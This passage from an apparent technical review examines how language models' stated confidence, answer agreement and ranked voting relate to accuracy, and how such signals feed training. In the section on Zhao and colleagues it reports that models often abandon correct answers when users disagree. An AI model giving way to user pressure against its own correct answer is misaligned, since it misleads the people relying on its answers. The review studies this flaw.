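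The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

If the model lowered every confidence by 20 points, the ECE would fall to 0.10 but the AUROC would stay at 0.71. The lower confidences would be closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but no more useful for deciding which labels to check.

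Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared stated confidence and agreement on 99 trivia questions.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash: ECE, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.03, 0.96 | 0.05, 0.94 |
| Confidence stated in a separate call | 0.13, 0.92 | 0.07, 0.96 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.06, 0.77 | 0.14, 0.79 |

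Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did, and asking for it along with the answer required no extra calls. But three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, which creates many ties, and the two models made only nine and eight errors. Mistakes in the answer key also matter at this scale. When Meyer and colleagues checked the supposed errors by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, and its calibration improved too.

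Stated confidence did less well on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The rank correlation with correct answers was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So neither measure is clearly better in general.

### Calibration in the fallacy study

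Jeong and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare their three ranked questions with the plain prompt. On all five datasets, confidence was closer to accuracy with the ranked questions, but the model was still overconfident. The diagrams cover only GPT-3.5, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to GPT-4 or the Llama models.

Higher accuracy alone could produce this result. On ARGOTARIO, the ranked questions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 50% to 84%. If its average confidence were 90% with both prompts, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 40 points to 6. On CLIMATE, where accuracy rose from 18% to 63%, the same confidence would shrink the gap from 72 points to 27. AUROC would better test whether the questions made the confidence scores better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

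The results for single questions are ambiguous in the same way. Jeong and colleagues found that the explanation question usually gave the best calibration, followed by the goal question and then the counterargument question. Accuracy followed the same order.

Jeong and colleagues also note that accuracy with the ranked questions is high even when confidence is low. They present this as a strength, but it also makes the confidence scores less useful, because someone who checked the low-confidence labels would find that many were already right.

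### Combining confidence from several framings

The simplest way to get a confidence score from several framings is to ask a question in different words and count how many answers agree. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses five wordings for each kind of fact. Its score is either the share of wordings that produce the chosen answer or that answer's average probability. With five wordings, the share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

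The paper also describes a version that gives no answer when too few wordings agree. Unanswered questions count as having no calibration error, so a method could improve its score just by answering less often. Comparing calibration scores fairly therefore requires knowing how many questions each method answered.

A method from 2024 uses explanations instead of paraphrases. In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) have a model write several explanations of a question. The model then judges how likely each explanation is to follow logically from the question, which gives the explanation a weight *w_n*. Finally, it reads the question with each explanation *e_n* and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The confidence in answer *a* is the weighted average

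P(a | q) = Σ w_n P(a | q, e_n) / Σ w_n.

Suppose one explanation of the Annie sentence is that the speaker generalizes about all girls. It gets a weight of 0.9, and the model then gives faulty generalization a probability of 80%. Another explanation, that the speaker appeals to popularity, gets a weight of 0.3, and the model then gives faulty generalization a probability of 20%. The combined confidence in faulty generalization is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2)/1.2, or 65%, compared with 50% without the weights.

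Becker and Soatto compared this with agreement among five step-by-step answers. The table shows averages over five multiple-choice datasets.

| Model | Agreement: ECE, AUROC | Weighted explanations: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.150, 0.789 | 0.189, 0.800 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.137, 0.801 | 0.139, 0.859 |

The explanations helped GPT-4 Turbo separate right from wrong answers, but they didn't improve calibration for either model. The higher AUROC arguably matters more than the lack of calibration gains, because someone with labelled examples can correct the average level of confidence afterwards, for instance by fitting a temperature. But each explanation needs three runs of the model (to write it, weigh it and answer with it), so the method takes 15 runs against 5 for the baseline. Ten more samples might also have improved the agreement score.

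The weights seem to add little. In an ablation with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average AUROC was 0.805 when every explanation counted equally and 0.811 with the weights. When Becker and Soatto kept the weights but counted one sampled answer per explanation instead of using the answer probabilities, the average fell to 0.767. The advantage over simple agreement therefore seems to come mostly from using the full probabilities rather than votes.

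More recent methods combine answers with stated confidence instead of only counting answers. *DirEAG* (2026) gives a model the same mathematics problem with five prompts that steer its confidence in different ways. It then uses the answer and stated confidence from each prompt to estimate a probability for every answer that appeared.

Any such combination has to allow for answers that repeat the same evidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied this with pairs of models that read each other's reasoning. If two models give the same answer with confidences *c₁* and *c₂*, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

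c = c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)].

The formula combines two confidences of 80% into 94%. But if the second model adds no information to the first, the right figure is still 80%. Elahi and colleagues found that the formula made the pairs overconfident. They corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of the combined confidence c, log(c/(1 − c)), by a number between 0 and 1 fitted on labelled examples. In the example above, multiplying by 0.5 brings the 94% back to 80%.

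The correction improved calibration but kept the answers in the same order, so it could not improve their ranking. Asking one model several differently framed questions probably requires a larger correction, because the answers share all of the model's learned errors.

Rephrasing may add little on newer models. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found that neither rephrasing the question nor asking the model to state its confidence did much better than plain resampling on four reasoning models.

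### What counterarguments do to confidence

In experiments by Koriat and colleagues, people became less overconfident when they wrote down a reason against their own answer. The closest equivalent for language models comes from debates. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' stated chances should average 50%.

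| Debate | After the first speech | After the last speech | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Against a copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Told to consider why it will win and why the opponent could | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |

The models became more confident during a debate after reading their opponents' arguments, even when the opponent was a copy of the same model. Asking them to consider how they could lose reduced the rise from more than 10 points to about 3, and a prompt to view the debate from a third-person perspective reduced it to 5.7.

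The instruction to consider losing mostly kept the overconfidence from growing, but final confidence was still 20 points too high on average. The instruction also asked for reasons to expect a win, so it resembles the condition in which Koriat's participants wrote one reason of each kind. The AI judges often disagreed, so Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably establish who had won. The debates therefore don't show whether confidence became better at distinguishing winners from losers.

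Contrary advice can also lower confidence too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, both of which they had invented so that they could control them. They measured Gemma's confidence by token probability and compared the change with the one given by Bayes' rule, which is correct if the stated accuracy is true.

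Suppose the model is 75% confident, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56,

so confidence should fall by 19 points. Gemma's confidence changed by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when the advice was contrary. In this example, that would take it down to about 27%, and the model would switch answers when it should have kept its own. Supporting advice had only about 1.1 times the correct effect.

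This overreaction was clearest when the prompt hid the model's first answer. With contrary advice, the model switched 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Showing the answer raised confidence by about 21 points even without any advice. When the answer was visible, the two biases partly cancelled out, leaving confidence about 9 points too high on average.

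These two biases may help to explain the debate results. A debating model can read its own earlier speeches, which could strengthen its confidence, just as seeing its first answer strengthened Gemma's. Its opponent argues for an assigned side, whereas Kumaran and colleagues presented the contrary answer as the judgement of a source with known accuracy. The studies also measured confidence differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

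The effect of a counterargument prompt therefore probably depends on whether the prompt shows the model's first answer and who the criticism seems to come from. Lower confidence alone isn't evidence of improvement, because lowering confidence equally on every answer wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from errors. A proper test would use questions with known answers, compare a counterargument with a supporting argument of the same length, and report both ECE and AUROC.

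Asking about error doesn't seem to be enough to make confidence more accurate. Meyer and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers, asked for the probability that they were wrong, and subtracted it from 100%. For Sonnet, a paraphrase of the original confidence question lowered AUROC from 0.96 to 0.93, and this reversed question lowered it to 0.91. With only eight errors, the drop could be due to chance. But equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold, so the wording could affect which answers a person checks.

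### When every answer repeats the same error

Checking whether a model's answers agree cannot reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning.

Tan and colleagues tested error detectors on four models and two sets of questions. A detector based on variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees the low scores. If every wrong answer has perfect agreement, a right answer can at best tie with it, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.5.

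The results for other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. When the model judged whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Token probability also did worse on self-consistent errors. A model that keeps repeating an error therefore tends to be confident in it by other measures as well.

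Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike also suggests this trend.

Ding measured how reliable agreement between answers is on difficult questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question. The table shows results on GPQA, where each question has four options.

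| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Right when agreement was at least 80% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80% | 52% | 61% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 72% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 52% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on about three quarters of the questions, but agreement that high raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1-mini, especially when it reasoned step by step.

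Other models also have this problem. In a smaller test with 48 questions and 10 samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where its agreement was at least 80%, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. For one question whose listed answer is B, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models in the test chose D.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that high-agreement answers from GPT-4.1 models were right only 42% to 83% of the time on GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition.

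On easier questions, the same level of agreement goes with much higher accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of 1,037 law school admission questions. The majority vote was wrong on only 10 questions, so at least about 99% of the unanimous answers were right. But the majority vote was right 99% of the time overall, so unanimity added little information here too. The accuracy of unanimous answers can therefore differ greatly between tests, and users need labelled examples from their own task to estimate it.

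### Whether a new framing reveals repeated errors

If resampling keeps producing the same wrong answer, a different framing might produce a different answer and so reveal the problem. Ding's data give some indirect evidence, because the participants wrote different prompts for the same questions. On 50% of the GPQA questions, at least one participant's GPT-4.1 run was confidently wrong, with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of the samples right. Every participant's run was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions.

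On the other 22% of questions, at least one participant's run did not repeat the confident error. This figure could overstate the effect of the prompts, since a small change in agreement can move a run across the threshold. But only about 2.5 participants on average ran each question, and more prompts might have revealed more errors.

Ding tested this more directly by changing the order of the answer options. For each of 48 questions, Ding drew 50 answers with the original order and 50 with each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Repeated sampling with a single order would have missed much of this instability.

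But reordering the options clearly changed some right answers too. Accuracy fell from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, although the samples are too small to be sure of either drop. To show that a new framing exposes errors, a study would have to start with questions on which all plain samples agree and check whether the new framing changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

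In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, most of the repeated errors remained after paraphrasing. The rest changed, so paraphrasing could flag some errors that resampling misses. However, Biéchy and colleagues found that paraphrasing had little overall advantage on reasoning models.

Asking a second model may reveal errors that the first makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve error detection. They trained one small classifier on the internal activations of the model that gave the answer and another on those of a second model reading the answer. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, combining the two classifiers raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models'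 internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

Different models shared more errors on GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences for certain letters. With only three wrong options, models give the same wrong answer more easily than on the open-ended questions Tan and colleagues used. Fallacy labels also come from a short list, so two models could easily agree on the wrong label for the Annie sentence.

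## How ranked answers are used to choose a result and to train models

Even an overconfident model can produce a useful ranking. A program can rank the framings before the model answers or the answers afterwards. It can then use the ranking to pick a result or produce training data for a later version of the model.

### Choosing a viewpoint before answering

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, had models choose between three viewpoints. In the direct view, the model answers as itself. In the role view, it answers as someone suited to the question, such as an expert. In the third-person view, it writes a short discussion between characters and bases its answer on that. They used a single prompt to have the model state its confidence in each view and answer from the one it rated highest, so the method takes one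 model call.

One question was whether failing to understand the root of a crisis means the same as failing to understand its solution. The model gave the third-person view 85%, the role view 70% and the direct view 60%. These percentages are predictions, because the model had not yet answered from any of the views. It then wrote a dialogue between Tom and Jerry and correctly answered that the two meanings are different. In the fallacy method, the confidence is for a label the model has already produced.

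The tests covered 12 tasks that depend on interpretation, including sarcasm, dark humour, ambiguous pronouns and social norms. The table shows average scores, which mix accuracy and F1.

| Model | Direct prompt | Simulated conversation | Vote over step-by-step answers | Most confident view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 60.5 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
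| GPT-3.5 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 80.8 |

Choosing a view beat the best alternative tested by 2.1 to 4.6 points. However, the vote is a less reliable baseline than it looks. On a task with 70 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 75.7% with a single step-by-step answer to 57.1% with the vote. Always giving the most common label also scores 57.1%, so the voting program may have misread the answers.

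To test the ranking itself, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made GPT-3.5 use a view it had ranked lower. Average accuracy fell from 77.9% with the first choice to 69.0% with the second and 60.9% with the last. A randomly chosen view scored 69.1%. Some of these figures must be wrong. The dark humour test has 80 questions, so every accuracy on it should be a multiple of 1.25%, but the three reported scores (56.59%, 37.98% and 53.49%) instead fit 258 questions, the size of the pronoun test. The pattern is the same without dark humour, with averages of 78.7% for the first choice, 70.1% for the second, 63.0% for the last and 70.5% for a random view.

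Part of the drop may come from the instruction to use a low-ranked view, rather than from the view itself. On four of the tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 use the same view for every question. The three views scored 63.5, 64.4 and 64.8, an average of 64.2. When the model used its first-, second- and third-ranked views instead, the scores on the same tasks were 70.0, 59.3 and 54.3, an average of 61.2. Both sets of runs use every view once on every question, so the averages should be about equal if the instruction has no effect. The 3-point shortfall suggests that a model answers worse when the prompt forces it to use a view it has just ranked low. The ranking still seems informative, since the first-ranked view scored at least 5 points higher than any fixed view.

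### Writing a case for every answer

*Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) ranks answers instead of viewpoints. In its method, Argument Generation, the model writes a case for and a case against every possible answer, ranks these pairs of arguments, and returns the answer with the strongest case. With three possible labels for the Annie sentence, the model would write six short arguments. In a second version, the model states what would have to be true for each answer to be right and ranks those assumptions by plausibility.

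They tested nine models on nine datasets and report that the method beat step-by-step prompting in 47 of the 81 combinations (58%), counting a win if either version did better. In their breakdown, the version with arguments won in 42 combinations and the version with assumptions in 38, each about half of the total. If all three methods were equally good and their scores varied independently, at least one of the two versions would beat the baseline two thirds of the time. The two versions' scores were similar, which lowers that figure, but 58% is still no evidence of a general advantage.

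The gain over step-by-step prompting was about 3 points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and 1 point for the two largest, which have 35 and 70 billion. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models can write a convincing case for a wrong answer, which makes the ranking harder. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 80.3% with step-by-step prompting and 75.3% when it had to argue for every option.

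In Formal Fallacies, one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether an argument is logically valid. With a plain prompt, eight of the nine models scored exactly 53.2%, presumably because they gave the same verdict every time. Arguing both sides raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 69.2%, compared with 63.2% for step-by-step prompting. But it lowered Llama-3-70B's score from 71.6% to 62.8%, so the effect depends on the model even on the same task.

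### Ranked ballots

An ordinary vote counts only the first choice in each sample, so an answer that always comes second gets no votes. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had models end each sample with a ranking of several answers, then combined the rankings using rules from elections.

Suppose nine samples for the Annie sentence produce these ballots:

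| Samples | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ad populum | Faulty generalization | False causality |
| 3 | False causality | Faulty generalization | Ad populum |
| 2 | Faulty generalization | False causality | Ad populum |

Plurality, the ordinary vote, picks ad populum, which has four first choices.

Instant runoff removes the label with the fewest first choices and moves each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, repeating until one label has more than half of the ballots. Here it removes faulty generalization first, and that label's two ballots move to false causality, which then wins five to four.

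The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Faulty generalization wins with 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 20 points, and the other two get 17 each.

The three rules give three different labels from the same ballots. Borda gives the right one here because many ballots rank it second. If those ballots ranked false causality second instead, Borda would give false causality.

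Wang, Wang and Huang also used reciprocal ranks, which give 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. Under this rule, ad populum wins in the example, averaging 0.63 to faulty generalization's 0.61, because a first place is worth twice as much as a second.

They tested the rules on six datasets with eight samples per question. The table shows average accuracy for four of their ten models.

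| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda count | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

The best rule added 5.33 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4-turbo. These gains amount to 19% of GPT-3.5's remaining errors and 4% of GPT-4-turbo's, so GPT-4-turbo's higher starting score doesn't explain the difference. The three rules usually scored within a point of one another.

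The majority vote used a prompt that asked for one answer, while the other rules used a prompt that asked for a ranking, so the prompt could account for some of the gain. With Llama-3-8B, taking the top answer from a single ranked response did not reliably improve on an ordinary response, which suggests that the ranking prompt alone does little. But when Wang, Wang and Huang kept only the first answer on each of the same model's ballots, the ranked methods still beat the majority vote on WikiData, a set of factual questions. These ballots no longer contained a ranking, so that gain must come from the prompt or from chance. On CommonsenseQA, the ranked methods needed at least two answers per ballot to beat the majority vote.

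Fewer ties may explain some of the rest. Majority votes tied on 5.1% of the CommonsenseQA questions, and reciprocal ranks reduced this to 2.3%. The whole gain on that dataset was 0.4 to 1.0 points, so better tie-breaking could account for it. Plain resampling could also reduce ties by drawing a ninth sample.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A program can also keep one answer per sample and give confident samples more weight. If sample *i* gives answer y_i with weight w_i, the result is

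y = argmax Σ w_i, summed over the samples with y_i = y.

Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 tests. Six methods each used one signal as the weight, such as the probability of the answer, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words like "maybe". The seventh combined all six signals using a formula fitted on MATH. About 14 of the tests should reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Only five did, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

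The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of the 65,576 comparisons. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Changes are rare because the minority samples need much larger weights to win. If eight votes split five to three, the average weight of the minority samples must be more than 1.67 times that of the majority. If the votes split six to two, it must be more than three times as large.

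Turning reasoning on can also change the sign of a weight. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, a higher probability for the answer's tokens went with right answers. With reasoning on, the fitted formula gave this probability a negative weight, meaning that higher values went with errors. Althoubi suggests that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer by then, so the probability measures how firmly it was settled. The combined formula separated right from wrong answers slightly better than simple agreement did on the data as a whole, but not on the four benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

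These tests used eight plain samples per question. They don't cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote, or samples from different framings, whose confidence may vary more.

### Right answers that lose the vote

A better way of choosing can help only if the right answer is among the samples. Nitarach's results on the AIMO 3 mathematics competition roughly indicate how often a right answer is sampled but not chosen. With up to eight attempts per problem, the gpt-oss-120b model solved an average of 39.3 of the 50 problems, and its best run solved 42. The competition's hosts estimated that the same model would produce at least one right answer in 20 attempts on about 45.5 problems (95% confidence interval 43 to 48), and in 100 attempts on about 49.

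Nitarach describes the gap between 42 and 45.5 as six points, but it is 3.5. The six probably comes from the average of 39.3, which is 6.2 points below 45.5. The average is also the fairer baseline, since 42 was the best of 21 runs.

Nitarach attributes the whole gap to right answers that were among the eight attempts but lost the vote. This doesn't follow from the figures, because one side of the comparison had 20 attempts and the other had at most eight. A right answer with a 5% chance in each attempt is almost twice as likely to appear in 20 attempts as in eight, so some of the problems in the gap had no right answer to choose. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* allows a cleaner comparison because both of its figures come from the same 16 responses. A right answer was present about 9 percentage points more often than it won the vote.

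The AIMO votes were already weighted by confidence. An attempt whose token probabilities had entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty, counted as 1 + 1/(H + 0.1) votes, so an attempt with an entropy of 0.1 had six votes and one with an entropy of 1 had 1.9. This weighting could have favoured the right answers that lost if the model had been more certain of them.

Nitarach proposed, but did not test, a checker that would run code against a problem's conditions, substitute the answer back into the equations or compare the candidate answers. Such a checker would raise the score only if it corrected more wrong votes than it overturned right ones. Suppose the vote picks the right answer on 39 of 50 problems, a right answer loses the vote on five, and no candidate is right on the other six. A checker that corrects three of the five must then overturn fewer than three of the 39 right votes, or less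 than 8%, to improve the score.

Model-based checkers often fall short of this. As a baseline, Wang, Wang and Huang used a trained Qwen2.5-7B model to score the solutions and pick the best. It beat the majority vote for five of their ten models and did worse for the other five, with an average difference of 0.1 points. For GPT-4-turbo, it reached 86.4%, compared with 86.9% for the vote. A 7-billion-parameter checker may be too weak to judge a stronger model's work.

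Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge recognizes the better of two answers 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first. It is always right when the better answer comes first, but only 60% of the time when it comes second. If the program asks in both orders, the verdict changes whenever the judge is guessing, and the program can use the vote for those pairs instead. Permutation self-consistency, a 2024 method that Wang, Wang and Huang cite, extends this idea to longer lists by combining the rankings of several shuffled copies.

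Shuffling doesn't remove other biases. A judge that prefers long or confident answers will prefer them in any order. In Argument Generation, where a model ranks arguments that it wrote itself, shuffling also doesn't make a persuasive argument for a wrong answer less persuasive.

### Turning a ranking into training data

A ranking can be used to choose a single answer, but it can also be used to train the model to make highly ranked answers more likely. A common method splits the ranking into pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. A ranking of *n* answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, if a model ranks faulty generalization above ad populum and ad populum above false causality, the ranking contains three pairs, and faulty generalization is the preferred answer in two of them.

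Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on such pairs. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one.

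Nothing in the formula depends on whether the preferred answer is right. The result depends entirely on where the ranking comes from.

### Confidence thresholds as labels

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*, used a model's confidence to make the pairs. They wanted to train the model to keep its answer when challenged if its confidence is high, and to change it if its confidence is low. Without such training, a model often abandons a correct answer as soon as the user disagrees.

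Zhao and colleagues first estimate how much the model's answers to a question vary. They sample 20 answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy, *SE* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each group. They convert this into a confidence of e^(−0.7 *SE*), which is 1 if all 20 samples agree and 0.62 if they split evenly between two meanings. To save time, they calculate the entropy for only a fifth of the questions and train a small network to predict it for the rest from the model's internal activations. They then lower the confidence for an answer that is less probable than the other samples.

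Next, they write an objection from a user and five possible replies, ranging from keeping the answer to agreeing fully with the user. The confidence determines which replies count as preferred.

| Confidence | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | Keep the answer, concede slightly, stay neutral | Lean towards the user, agree fully |
| Middle third | Concede slightly, stay neutral, lean towards the user | Keep the answer, agree fully |
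| Bottom third | Stay neutral, lean towards the user, agree fully | Keep the answer, concede slightly |

Each conversation gives three preferred and two rejected replies, which make six pairs. The thresholds are relative, so a third of the answers always count as confident, however accurate the model is.

This procedure can reinforce a repeated error. In the training conversations, the user gives the right answer whenever the model's answer is wrong. If the model labels the Annie sentence ad populum in all 20 samples, its confidence is near the maximum. The user correctly replies that the sentence is a faulty generalization, and the model is then trained to reject the correction.

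To test the method, Zhao and colleagues used each question in two conversations. In one, the model's first answer was right and the user argued for a wrong one. In the other, the model's first answer was wrong and the user argued for the right one. A model that always keeps its answer, or always gives way, scores 50% on average. The table shows how often the model ended with the right answer, before and after training.

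| Model and questions | Started right, before and after | Started wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, mathematics | 23.9%, 65.7% | 79.3%, 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, formal logic | 87.0%, 100.0% | 39.1%, 48.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, common sense | 70.5%, 89.7% | 32.6%, 31.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, mixed reasoning | 27.3%, 72.7% | 73.1%, 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 19.8%, 30.4% | 95.7%, 100.0% |
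| Llama-3-8B, formal logic | 1.3%, 72.3% | 99.3%, 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, common sense | 41.0%, 61.1% | 60.9%, 80.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed reasoning | 27.4%, 49.3% | 92.1%, 99.0% |

In all eight rows, training helped the models keep right answers and raised the average of the two conditions. But in four rows the models corrected wrong answers less often after training. The largest drops were about 21 percentage points, for Vicuna on mathematics and Llama on logic. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the models changing their answers less often, whether right or wrong, though the higher averages show that they also became better at telling which side was right.

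The test is weaker evidence about errors that the model makes in every sample. Since every question appears with both a right and a wrong first answer, Zhao and colleagues must have supplied at least one of them. The model may never have given many of the wrong answers confidently on its own. A stricter test would use only questions that the model gets wrong in all 20 samples and measure how often it accepts a correction before and after training.

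### The majority vote as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. When the right answer is unknown, the program can give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. Researchers have trained models this way on mathematics problems without an answer key.

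The effect follows from the theory of voting. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right one 40% and a third one 15%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote and gets the reward. In the simplest form of this training, each answer's score changes by

η p_a (r_a − r̄),

where η is the step size, p_a the answer's probability, r_a its reward and r̄ the average reward. With η = 1, one step raises the wrong answer from 45% to 55% and lowers the right one from 40% to 32%. Further steps widen the gap. If the right answer had started in front, the same steps would have made the model more reliable. Training on the vote therefore makes a model more consistent on every question, and more accurate only where its most common answer was already right.

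Using different framings could improve the reward, because a vote across them can still pick the right answer when each framing leads the model towards a different wrong one. Training could then teach the model to give the right answer under every framing. But if all the framings lead to the same wrong answer, training strengthens that answer. This may be common with paraphrases, since most of the consistent errors in the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova remained after paraphrasing.

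Training can also make later votes less informative. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues which found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards narrows the range of reasoning steps a model explores. Those rewards came from known answers, so variety can fall even when the reward isn't faulty. The loss matters more when the reward is a vote, because voting can correct errors only when the samples differ.

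### Learning which framing to use

Known answers avoid the problem of rewarding shared errors. Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *MIRAGE*, used them to train a small model, the selector, to choose among 20 ways of looking at a problem, such as algebra, probability or network flow. For each training question, the selector picks a set of perspectives. A second model, which doesn't change during training, solves the problem once from each, and a majority vote gives the answer. The selector's reward is

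r = 1 − 0.05 × k/20 if the vote is right, and −0.05 × k/20 if it is wrong,

where *k* is the number of perspectives. Each perspective costs 0.0025, so adding one pays off if it raises the chance of a right vote by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If every perspective leads to the same wrong answer, no selection earns the 1, and the selector learns only to spend less on such questions.

Lagzian and colleagues trained the selector on 5,700 questions from MMLU. On other questions from that test, it chose an average of 8.1 perspectives and scored 74.0%. Eight random perspectives scored 63.1%, and all 20 scored 74.5%. The choice of perspectives mattered, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the selector adapts its choice to each question, since using the same eight good perspectives every time could also beat eight random ones.

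With the trained selector, the solver works through the perspectives in ranked order and stops once its confidence passes a threshold. If its confidence never passes the threshold, the program combines the answers. The table compares this method with a step-by-step prompt and with five votes from Dipper, the method that picks a varied set of prompts, on 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Step by step | Dipper, five votes | MIRAGE | Perspectives used by MIRAGE |
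|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 1.30 |
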